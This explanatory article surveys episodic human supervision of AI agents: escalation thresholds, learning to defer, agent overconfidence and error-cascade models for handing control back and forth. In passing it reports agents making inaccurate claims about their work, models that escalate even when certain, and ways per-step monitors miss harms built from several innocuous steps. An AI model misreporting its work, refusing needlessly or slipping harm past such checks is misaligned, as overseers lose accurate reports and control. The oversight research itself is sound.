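# Episodic Human Supervision and Constant Human Guidance of AI Systems

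## What episodic supervision means

Under episodic supervision, an AI system works alone and a person takes part only when the system asks, a rule or automatic check requires it, the person chooses to step in, or a review is due. Under constant guidance, a person directs, approves or watches every step the system takes. Engineers worked out much of the theory of human supervision decades ago for aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles. That theory now matters for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can use tools to act, such as by running code or sending messages.

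Suppose a software maintainer wants an agent to clean up a code repository by deleting unused files, updating old libraries and repairing failing tests. Under constant guidance, the agent stops before every command and waits for her approval, even to list the files in a folder or open one of them. If the job takes 300 commands, she has to make 300 decisions, nearly all of them trivial, and stay at her desk until it ends.

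Or she can write down the goal and a few limits, start the agent and do something else. Two hours in, the agent reaches a folder of old test data that has no backup. Deleting it would be an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can practically undo, so the agent stops and asks her whether to delete it. She looks at the folder, says no, and the agent works for another hour. Then she reads the changes, runs the tests and accepts or rejects the result.

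This second way of working is episodic supervision. When the agent passed the decision about the folder to the maintainer, its supervisor, that was an *escalation*. The point at which the deletion could not go ahead without permission is an *approval gate*. A person controls this gate, but software can control one too. An *unattended stretch* is the time or number of steps a system works between two moments of human involvement, such as the two hours before the question and the hour after it.

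Software projects already combine the two arrangements. Apache Magpie, for example, has guidance on how much freedom to give an agent for different chores. For one chore, the maintainer approves a plan once, and the agent then works through 20 pull requests (proposed code changes), pausing only when one does not fit the plan. An agent that reads test logs and deletes failing test files gets much less freedom. Either a person supervises it closely, or it proposes the deletions and someone else makes them.

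### Sheridan's supervisory control

The standard account of this kind of work comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) defined supervisory control as a person interpreting events with a computer's help and setting subgoals, which a computer then tries to reach automatically. The term comes from management. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained that a supervisor of people gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor's involvement depends on how capable the staff are.

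The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps. She plans what the machine should do, teaches it the plan (in the repository case, by writing instructions), monitors its work, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the experience to plan better. She makes small adjustments almost immediately while monitoring. New instructions follow an intervention after a longer delay, and she applies what she has learned to the next plan only at long intervals. Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous", partly because nobody can be aware of everything that happens in a complex, semi-autonomous system. The system therefore has to alert her to conditions that may need her attention.

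A supervisor can intervene without taking over. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong path, even though its own earlier search had located the file. Later it reported that some setup was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that setup. After the failed read, a supervisor could have taken control, checked the agent's later statements more carefully, or let it carry on.

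Supervisory control commonly takes one of two forms. In one, a process runs on its own, and a person checks it from time to time and changes its program if she sees a need. In the other, the machine carries out an instruction alone, reports the result and waits for the next instruction. If the supervisor fails to turn up, a machine that waits for instructions loses time, while a process that runs on its own keeps acting and does more damage if it has gone wrong.

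Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they supervised. The researchers showed them Sheridan's scheme before they drew, so the overall likeness between the diagrams and the scheme is weak evidence that a scheme made for industrial machinery fits coding agents. The differences are more informative. Developers largely merged teaching into planning, because a plan in plain English already serves as the instruction. They also added a separate stage called waiting, in which they planned another task, supervised another agent or watched YouTube, and they separated reviewing finished work from monitoring work in progress.

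Park and colleagues then studied developers' discussions on Reddit. In 30 threads they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. These counts reflect what people write about, in threads chosen because they held a lot of such material, and do not measure working time. They are still consistent with an argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026). Drawing on Sheridan, they argue that the more a process runs by itself, the less its supervisor can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automation, so her useful work shifts to giving instructions beforehand and inspecting the work afterwards.

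### Five questions for placing a system

A person can supervise an AI system by approving every command, by reviewing the work once at the end, or in many ways in between. Five questions are enough to classify most of these arrangements.

Contact between an AI system and its human supervisor may be started by either of them, by a timetable, or by software that stands between them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that is unsure sends its request to an orchestrator, the program that coordinates several agents. The orchestrator decides whether to pass the request to a human, so an agent can ask for help without any human receiving the request. The orchestrator can also call for a review that no agent requested, for instance because costs are mounting.

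Human contact with the system can come before, during or after an action, and clock time is a poor guide to which. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that if an organisation holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, the reviewer can still stop any of them. Someone who reads a log of decisions already in force can only change how the system behaves next time. A person can also act well in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do and revising them after each inspection.

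Systems under episodic supervision differ in whether they wait for the human's answer. Baum and Laux discuss an old scale of automation levels on which two neighbouring levels differ in this way. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the supervisor has fallen asleep, the computer does nothing under the approval rule but carries out every suggestion under the veto rule. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that long-running agents periodically time out and stay stopped until a human has reviewed and reauthorised them, so that a missing response is safe.

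The errors a supervisor can catch depend on what they are shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. But in a user study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people also missed small but consequential errors when the display listed an agent's actions at length. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes something in between, where each escalation includes the state of the task, the agent's proposed action, its confidence and the relevant constraints.

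A supervisor may have the power to decide or only to advise. If an agent asks her only after taking an irreversible action, she has neither power, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange notification rather than control.

The table applies the questions to three cases: the agent from the repository example, a robotaxi whose remote staff advise it without steering, and a driver-assistance system that steers and controls following distance while the driver must watch the road.

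| | Coding agent | Robotaxi with remote advisers | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact? | The agent at a gate; the maintainer at the final review | Usually the car, when its software cannot resolve a scene | The driver, at any moment; the car can also sound a warning |
| Before, during or after? | Before a risky deletion; after everything else | During the trip, before a difficult manoeuvre | During |
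| Does the system wait? | Yes, at the gate | Where it can stop safely | No |
| What does the person see? | The proposed command; later, the changed files | Camera images and a map | The road itself |
| Who has the last word? | The maintainer | The car's software, which may decline the advice | The driver, except when the car brakes faster than anyone could react |

Driver assistance belongs at the constant end because the driver must keep watching the road, even though the car steers. The other two are episodic, but a pause has different effects in each. A repository stays as it was while the agent waits for an answer, but a stopped car may block a junction.

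The answers to the five questions can also differ between decisions made by the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs confirmation for each lane change, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before any human could react. If the owner can adjust how sensitive the braking is, she still has some influence over it, but only in advance. It is therefore safer to ask the five questions about each kind of decision than about the vehicle as a whole.

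### In the loop and on the loop

Most writing on the subject instead uses the labels *human in the loop* and *human on the loop*. Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the system needs to produce any decision. A human on the loop stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

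Defined this way, the labels cover only whether the system waits, not the other four questions, so they do not separate constant guidance from episodic supervision. The maintainer who approves 300 commands and the one who hears from her agent once in three hours are both in the loop, though the second is in it only for that one deletion. Similarly, the driver who watches every second of a journey and an auditor who reads the logs on Fridays are both on the loop.

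Other authors use the same words differently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Cheng and Cheng use "human in the loop" for nearly the opposite of approving each decision: systems in which the AI makes the routine decisions and calls on people selectively. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace part of the confusion to three separate origins of the term. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human supplies training data.

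Neither label indicates whether the person is paying attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight, and that proper oversight is done from on the loop. This goes too far if it means that approval gates do not count as supervision. In the repository example, the gate saved the folder because the maintainer looked before she answered. Shavit and colleagues regard human approval of very consequential actions as a standard safeguard, but they worry about people who must approve so many actions that they hurry.

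In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) prefer to drop the loop metaphor. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public without disclosing what the human does, much as greenwashing reassures people about a product's effect on the environment. They also see a legal temptation to add a nominal human, since some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing and so would no longer apply. They want designers to state instead who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference.

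The machine-learning meaning is separate, because human feedback during training differs from supervision of a system in use. A person who labels examples or corrects a robot during training changes how the system will behave later, while a supervisor deals with what it is doing or has just done in real use. Wilson and colleagues stress that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight.

One human intervention can serve as both supervision and training, and the two purposes can conflict. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a case in which a robot's grip begins to slip and a person takes over and completes the lift. The rescue worked as supervision, but if the training process then treats the whole sequence as a success, it may strengthen the movement that needed correcting.

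### Why constant guidance becomes impractical

If an agent issues a command every ten seconds and its supervisor needs fifteen seconds to read and judge each one, an hour of uninterrupted work by the agent gives her ninety minutes of reading. If the agent instead waits for her to review each command, the job takes two and a half times as long, and she spends all of it at the screen because the ten-second gaps between reviews are too short for other work. Faster agents make this ratio worse. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents already produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. They add that the reviewer has to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools and the details it passes to them while pursuing the goal she started it for.

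The supervisor's load also grows with the number of items to review. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence continuously, at dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed every item, she would be back to making decisions one by one, and could nearly as well have answered the mail herself. Reviewing everything becomes unworkable sooner with several agents, and some of the developers in Park and colleagues' study supervised other agents while they waited.

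Agents can also run for long periods between human checks. One developer on Reddit described relying on a careful plan and leaving agents to run for days. A developer could make an agent stop for approval at every command for a week, but she would lose the reason for delegating. She would probably also judge the actions less well, because people who approve a long run of harmless actions stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* overstates the difficulty when it calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for agents that plan and act over a long task.

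Checking only the overall results avoids this burden but can come too late. Baum and colleagues warn that many small, unremarkable acts can add up to harm that becomes visible only once the damage is done. They propose writing the conditions for escalation into the agent's instructions before it starts. Cheng and Cheng list the usual conditions: a large financial or operational impact, confidence below a set threshold, an unfamiliar case, or a rule that requires a human decision. For robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds two more: the robot is about to make irreversible physical contact, or signals conflict about whether an action succeeded. Someone still has to decide how large an impact, or how low a confidence, justifies interrupting a person.

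## How to calculate when a human should be called

Whether to interrupt a supervisor depends on the value of her time and how much harm she is likely to prevent. Six quantities are enough for a first calculation. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, and L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. Let r be the supervisor's catch rate, the share of harmful actions she stops, and f her false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions she stops. Let D be the value of the work lost or repeated after each false alarm, and c the value of the supervisor's time and the agent's wait each time it asks.

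A system that acts without asking has an expected loss of p × L. A system that asks pays c every time. It still suffers L if the action is harmful and she misses it, which has probability p × (1 − r), and it suffers D if the action is sound and she stops it, which has probability (1 − p) × f. Asking is therefore cheaper when

p × L > c + p × (1 − r) × L + (1 − p) × f × D.

Taking the harm she would miss off both sides leaves the rule for escalation:

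**p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D.**

The left side is the loss she prevents on average, and the right side is the average price of involving her. Solving for p gives the threshold above which it pays to ask:

p* = (c + f × D) / (r × L + f × D).

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, a wrong deletion would cost $5,000, and a question costs $4. We ignore false alarms for now, so f = 0. If the supervisor catches 90% of harmful actions, the threshold is 4 / 4,500, or about 0.09%, and the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above roughly one in 1,100. If she catches only 5%, the threshold is 4 / 250, or 1.6%, about one in 60.

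| Catch rate r | Threshold with no false alarms | Threshold if f = 5% and D = $100 | Loss below which asking never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.20% | $4.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.36% | $8 |
| 0.2 | 0.40% | 0.90% | $20 |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 3.5% | $80 |

A poor reviewer is therefore worth calling less often. This can feel wrong, because a careless reviewer leaves more danger in place. But at a 1% chance of harm, a question to the good reviewer prevents $45 of expected loss for $4, while the same question to the poor one prevents $2.50. The remaining danger is a reason to improve the review or to restrict what the agent may do. It is no reason to send more questions to someone who waves them through. (These catch rates are only illustrative; a later section reports measured ones.)

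The last column of the table follows from the formula, because when c is at least r × L, the threshold reaches 100% and no action justifies a question. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. Under that rule, review is worthwhile only if the chance that a field is wrong exceeds c / L plus the error rate that remains after review. If reviewers leave errors in 2% of the fields they review, and c and L are as above, the threshold is 2.08%. Reviewing a field that is 99% likely to be right would make it less accurate on average.

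The rule compares averages, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million the same as a certain loss of $5,000. An organisation that could not survive losing $5 million should ask sooner. The rule also assumes that p and L are known and that r is fixed, and most of the practical difficulty comes from these three assumptions.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea is older than AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow gave the best rule for when a pattern recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should reject an input instead of classifying it. The system finds the most probable class and accepts it if its probability meets a threshold. Otherwise, it rejects the input. With a higher threshold, the system makes fewer errors but rejects more inputs, including some it would have classified correctly.

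The costs of an error and a rejection determine how sure the system must be to answer. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above 80%, so an exact estimate is unnecessary and 88% leads to the same decision as 96%.

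Chow's rule is the escalation inequality with r = 1 and f = 0. It assigns the same penalty to every rejection and does not account for what happens to the case afterwards. This suits a machine whose rejected cases go to a reliable clerk, but it suits a hospital less well, because the doctor who receives the hard cases also makes mistakes, and makes them more often on some kinds of case than on others.

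Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the human's actual errors and called the result *learning to defer*. Their model gives two outputs for each case: a prediction, and a switch s that is 1 if the case goes to the human and 0 if the model's own prediction stands. Training minimises the loss of the two together, summed over all cases:

system loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss].

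Older methods used a constant penalty instead of the human's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never errs, so rejection is a special case of deferral.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma. It is unreliable on a rare form without pigment, so under Chow's rule it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor knows a disease well, the model should pass cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident. A system that models only its own errors gets both decisions wrong. Likewise, if the doctor's judgement is biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group. Madras and colleagues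 tested their method with simulated decision-makers because records of real ones were hard to obtain.

The system loss is awkward to train on directly. It counts mistakes, and a count moves in jumps, while neural networks learn from smooth slopes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions if the model is flexible enough and has enough data. They treat "defer" as one more answer next to the ordinary classes. The network spreads a total score of 1 over all the answers, and the loss on each training case is

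−log(score of the correct class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(score of "defer").

When the expert was wrong on a training case, only the first term remains and the network learns the correct class in the usual way. When the expert was right, the network also lowers its loss by raising the score of "defer". With unlimited data, the score of each class settles at that class's probability divided by 1 + e, where e is the chance that the expert is right, and the score of "defer" settles at e / (1 + e). If the best class has a probability of 0.7 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the scores are 0.7 / 1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers. In general, it defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. For a choice between allowing and stopping an action, this is the escalation inequality when asking carries no penalty and both kinds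 of mistake are equally bad.

Mozannar and Sontag show how a simpler method, training the model alone and comparing it with a separate estimate of the expert's reliability, can fail. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The classifier can only draw a straight line. Trained alone, it fits one line to both groups and separates the classes in neither. Training it together with the deferral decision avoids this, because the larger group goes to the expert and the classifier can fit its line to the smaller group, whose classes a straight line can separate.

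The method needs a record of the expert's decision and the right answer for each training case. Hospitals and content moderators may have such records. They are harder to collect for a coding agent, because when a supervisor blocks a command, nobody finds out what the command would have done.

### What recent work has added

Much of the later theory concerns better training losses. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) notes that the 2020 loss and a 2022 alternative can both fail to find a perfect division of labour even when the model can represent one, and it seeks losses that avoid this. Other work widens the choice of whom to ask. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the system picks among several experts, each of which can be a person or another model with its own cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional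 Advice* (2026) adds a fee for each consultation, so the best choice is the expert with the lowest sum of expected error and fee. An agent could use the same sum to choose among a cheap automatic check, a stronger model and a senior engineer.

A second group of papers drops the assumption that the human performs equally well all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses curves from psychology to account, during training, for how human accuracy falls as workload grows. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also considers experts whose skill changes.

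*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a supervisor of coding agents who is perfectly reliable for her first C reviews. Each further review lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. A language model scored 125 actions for risk, and Turan varied the score above which an action went to the supervisor. With C = 25, the best policy sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when she reviewed everything. With C = 50, the best policy sent her 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when she reviewed everything.

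The simulation uses a deliberately hard set of actions, and its best point is below 100% because it assumes fatigue, as Turan says. Still, it shows that each question lowers r for later questions, so the true cost of a question is more than the $4 in the simple inequality. When r falls to 0.2, the threshold in the folder example rises from 0.09% to 0.4%. Asking selectively also has a little experimental support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 result in which targeted escalation raised the catch rate by about 15 percent over blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1%, and warns that the gain may not hold at other settings. A question also costs more when reviewers are busy, as *Queue & AI* (2026) calculates for requests that wait in a queue.

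A third line of work examines how language models decide whether to call a human when they haven't been trained to make that decision. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions with recorded human answers, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment is toxic. Each model saw how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases, made its own prediction, and then chose to act on it or escalate. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it would mostly act even at accuracies only slightly above chance. Two other models had fitted thresholds above 100%, which means they would mostly escalate even when certain to be right. Neither model size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

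The threshold for calling a human should follow from the costs of wrong decisions and escalations. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The smallest Qwen model in the study chose the lower-cost option in 62% of cases. Telling it the cost ratio raised this to only 64%, and letting it reason at length without the ratio had no effect, but doing both raised it to 79%. Further training on worked examples of the cost calculation raised it to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision absent from the training data.

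That last result is less reassuring than it sounds because the prompt gave the model its chance of being right, leaving it only the arithmetic to do. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed this information, the trained model made up an accuracy figure and its score fell to about 84%. Their cost formula also assumes that escalated cases always end well. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also explicitly assumes perfect reviewers, so that reviewer error does not obscure the other effects. Such results describe the system's half of the problem well, but an operator who copies their thresholds will call reviewers too often if those reviewers miss many errors.

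### The rule of thumb for agents

Few agent developers can estimate six quantities for every command. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a shorter rule: call a human if the agent's confidence is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the run has exceeded its budget. Variants are common. *Think Before You Act* (2026) has the agent escalate actions that a rule prohibits outright, irreversible actions, and cases where it cannot tell whether it has permission. The agent must also state the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation, and its reasoning. *VeriOS* (2025) describes two agents that operate computers or phones. One calls a person when its confidence score falls too low, and the other when a situation looks unlike its training data.

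The rule of thumb roughly approximates the inequality. Low confidence stands in for a high p and irreversibility for a high L, while the budget limits how much a run can spend before somebody looks at it. The rule leaves out the catch rate and the burden of false alarms, so it triggers a review under the same conditions whether the reviewer is tired or fresh.

The rule also joins its conditions with "or", whereas the inequality multiplies its terms. The rule escalates a routine email confirming a meeting because the email can't be unsent, even though a mistake would cost a few dollars at most. Conversely, it lets an agent that is 97% sure of a price change in a web shop go ahead, because the change is reversible and within budget. But if a wrong price would cost $5,000 in bad orders before anyone corrected it, asking the good reviewer would have prevented $135 of expected loss for $4.

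#### Confidence that does not track success

A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the cases rated at 80% turn out well, and likewise for other ratings. Agents' scores are often poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then inspected each finished patch and estimated whether it worked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

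| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, which is a harder problem than a uniform error. If every estimate were 40 points too high, an operator could subtract 40. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a successful patch received a higher estimate than a failed one. The three models reached between 51% and 58%, and guessing gives 50%. When a score ranks cases almost at random, no threshold can make it useful.

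Estimates made partway through a task were no better as a trigger. Confidence fell during the task in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A system that called a human whenever confidence dropped would have done so in most runs, including ones that went on to succeed. *Last Step Matters* (August 2026) found a similar gap on long tasks. Halfway through, confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was better calibrated, but the work was already done.

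The wording of the question affects the agent's estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed patches it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. If people had reviewed only the patches rated below 70%, they would still not have seen close to half of the failures. For GPT, the change lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally, so simply correcting the scores would have worked as well. For the other two models, it seemed to separate good patches from bad ones somewhat better, though with 100 tasks this could be chance.

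Trained estimators may do better than asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) collects signals from a whole run, because errors compound from step to step, and trains a small separate model to convert those signals into a probability of success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that continually estimates its chance of eventual success and hands the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. It proves that the benefit depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, but leaves open whether the signals from current models are good enough. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) had already raised a similar concern, warning that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are themselves estimated from data.

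A low confidence score can help find work that needs checking, but it is a poor guard against rare disasters. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence score should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because many different next steps may be acceptable and nobody can label each one right or wrong. That is sensible for training, but p in the inequality is the chance that this particular action does harm. An agent can fail at a task without harming anything, or fix every failing test but delete the only copy of a data set in the process. In the folder example, the agent would also have to distinguish a 0.05% chance of harm from a 0.15% chance, when the measured errors run to tens of percentage points.

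#### Losses that nobody has priced

The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to L. If the folder is worth $500 instead of $5,000, the threshold for a good reviewer rises from 0.09% to 0.9%. Designers usually have to choose L themselves. Turan set the penalty for letting a forbidden action through at 50 times the penalty for a needless question, and the policy with the lowest total penalty on the test set was then to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have favored a different policy.

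People may not agree on which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles, it called 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as a cautious one. Simulated reviewers are weak evidence about real ones, but the disagreement is easy to understand, since the loss often depends on facts outside the command. Deleting a project's folder of downloaded packages looks alarming but is harmless, because a standard tool can download them again. Resetting a repository to an earlier state is routine but destroys any work its owner has not saved elsewhere. A fixed list of irreversible commands will therefore flag some harmless actions and miss some destructive ones. The list is still useful where L is plainly enormous, since the inequality then favours asking a human at almost any plausible value of p.

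#### Steps that each look safe

Small risks that merely add up are less of a problem for the inequality than they seem. Suppose an agent runs 300 commands, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of causing a $5,000 loss. Each command is below the 0.09% threshold, but together they carry a 14% chance of at least one loss and an expected loss of $750. Asking a human about all 300 would cost $1,200 and prevent only $675 of that loss, so the agent is right not to ask. Reviewing the finished run once may be better value, and a later section covers how often to do that.

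The rule fails when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose an agent exports some customer records to a file so that it can run a realistic test. Later it copies the project folder to a shared drive, as it does every evening. The next day it makes the drive readable by anyone with the link, because a contractor needs the test results. Each step has a good reason and a tiny p when judged alone. But after the first two steps, the third is almost certain to leak the records, and a check that evaluates each command separately cannot detect this.

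*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, partly addresses the problem with an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (a read-only database query) to 1 (sending an authorisation to release a weapon). The agent keeps a running total and must stop for human reauthorisation when it reaches a limit set by the commander. It must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they will use, so the operator can step in early. This catches a long series of slightly irreversible actions. It would help less with the customer records, since exporting and copying a file would both score close to zero.

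The alternative is to judge the sequence itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests having a second agent read the live record of the work when a decision depends on the order of actions, changing conditions or how tools interact. Human reviewers would calibrate this agent and give the final verdict. But when harmful actions are rare, most of the agent's flags can be false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound actions, a million of them produce 10,000 false alarms. If the same stream contains 100 harmful actions and the agent flags every one, only about one in a hundred of the flags the supervisor has to read is genuine.

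### Letting recent errors count

So far p has depended on the action and perhaps on the steps that led to it, but it may also depend on the agent's recent record. For example, a coding agent might misread a failing test and edit the wrong file, which produces misleading output that leads to another wrong diagnosis. If one error makes another more likely, a system that has just made an error should be supervised more closely for a while.

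*When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, by Haoze Yan and colleagues, describes this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. In its simplest form the error rate at any moment is

rate = base rate + jump × Σ e^(−decay × time since each past error).

As an illustration, suppose an agent has a base rate of 0.1 errors an hour, a jump of 0.6 after each error and a decay of 1 per hour. A first error raises the rate to 0.7 an hour. Without another error, the rate falls to 0.32 after one hour and 0.13 after three. If a second error comes an hour after the first, their effects add up and the rate rises to 0.92. Over a long period, this agent averages 0.25 errors an hour, two and a half times its base rate, because each error leads to an average of 0.6 further errors, which lead to others.

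These rates can go into the inequality. Suppose the agent acts every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and every error costs $5,000. In a calm period the chance of harm per action is 0.1 / 360, or about 0.03%, which is below the good reviewer's threshold of 0.09%. Just after an error the chance is 0.19%, and it takes almost exactly an hour to fall below the threshold. On this calculation the agent should escalate every action for an hour after a mistake and then go back to working alone. But 360 questions in an hour would exhaust the supervisor. It may be better for the supervisor to take over the work and hand it back later, which is the decision that Yan and colleagues study.

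The model distinguishes *action errors*, which are invalid actions, from *state errors*, which are false beliefs about the project. In the recorded session described earlier, the failed read was an action error and the mistaken report about the setup was a state error. Errors of either kind can make both kinds more frequent.

#### Tests on recorded work

Yan and colleagues used two archives to test whether past errors help predict later ones. The first, AgentLogs, records coding agents working on GitHub. They took 163 sessions from five repositories, fitted the Hawkes model on 85 and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The comparison model used the repository, the type of AI model and the age of the session, but not the earlier errors. The Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 nats, a unit of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On average, this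 made the observed timing about a fifth more likely per error. For timing and type of error together, the gain was 15.3 nats (interval 6.1 to 25.2).

The second archive, ODCV-Bench, holds 950 runs by 12 models on tasks whose goals conflict with their constraints. It has no clock times, so the analysis counted decisions instead of minutes. Of 9,017 scored decisions, 270 contained a technical failure, such as a missing argument or a call to a nonexistent tool. Using past failures improved the prediction by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 7.0.

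Both intervals exclude zero, but the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. Only eight of the 78 AgentLogs test sessions had more than one error, and only 23 errors followed an earlier one. An earlier split of the same data, with 26 test sessions, gave a timing gain of 1.9 nats with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5. Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory, and their intervals don't account for the other specifications tried earlier or for uncertainty in the error labels.

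The ODCV-Bench result rests on far more data, but its failures are mostly malformed commands, which are weak evidence about serious mistakes. Neither archive shows that one error causes the next, because a hard stretch of a task can produce several errors close together even if none causes another. A recent error is a reason to watch more closely in either case, but the supervisor's next step depends on the cause. Correcting the first error prevents others if errors spread, whereas the difficulty remains after the correction if the task is simply hard.

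#### A learned policy for taking and returning control

The second half of the paper assumes that errors spread and that checking reduces how much they spread. It looks for the best policy for switching between two modes. In one, a human directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much effort to put into checking. In the other, the AI works alone. Errors damage the project, and human time, unstable progress, and each switch between modes also lower the policy's score.

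The policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many courses of action in a simulator and keeps what scores well. Yan and colleagues give the policy 40 running tallies of past errors, 20 for each of two kinds. Every error adds one to each tally of its kind, and the tallies then fade at different speeds, so together they record how recent and how closely spaced the errors have been. The policy sets how urgently control should pass between the human and the AI, but the exact timing is partly random. In the simulated run shown in the paper, the urgency of a human takeover rises after errors. During quiet periods under human control, checking decreases and the urgency of returning control to the AI grows.

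Each policy ran 4,096 times from each starting mode. The scores are in arbitrary units, and higher is better.

| Policy | Start with the AI in control | Start with the human in control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with error memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Same method without the tallies | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | not applicable |
| Human in control throughout | not applicable | −96.0 |
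| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

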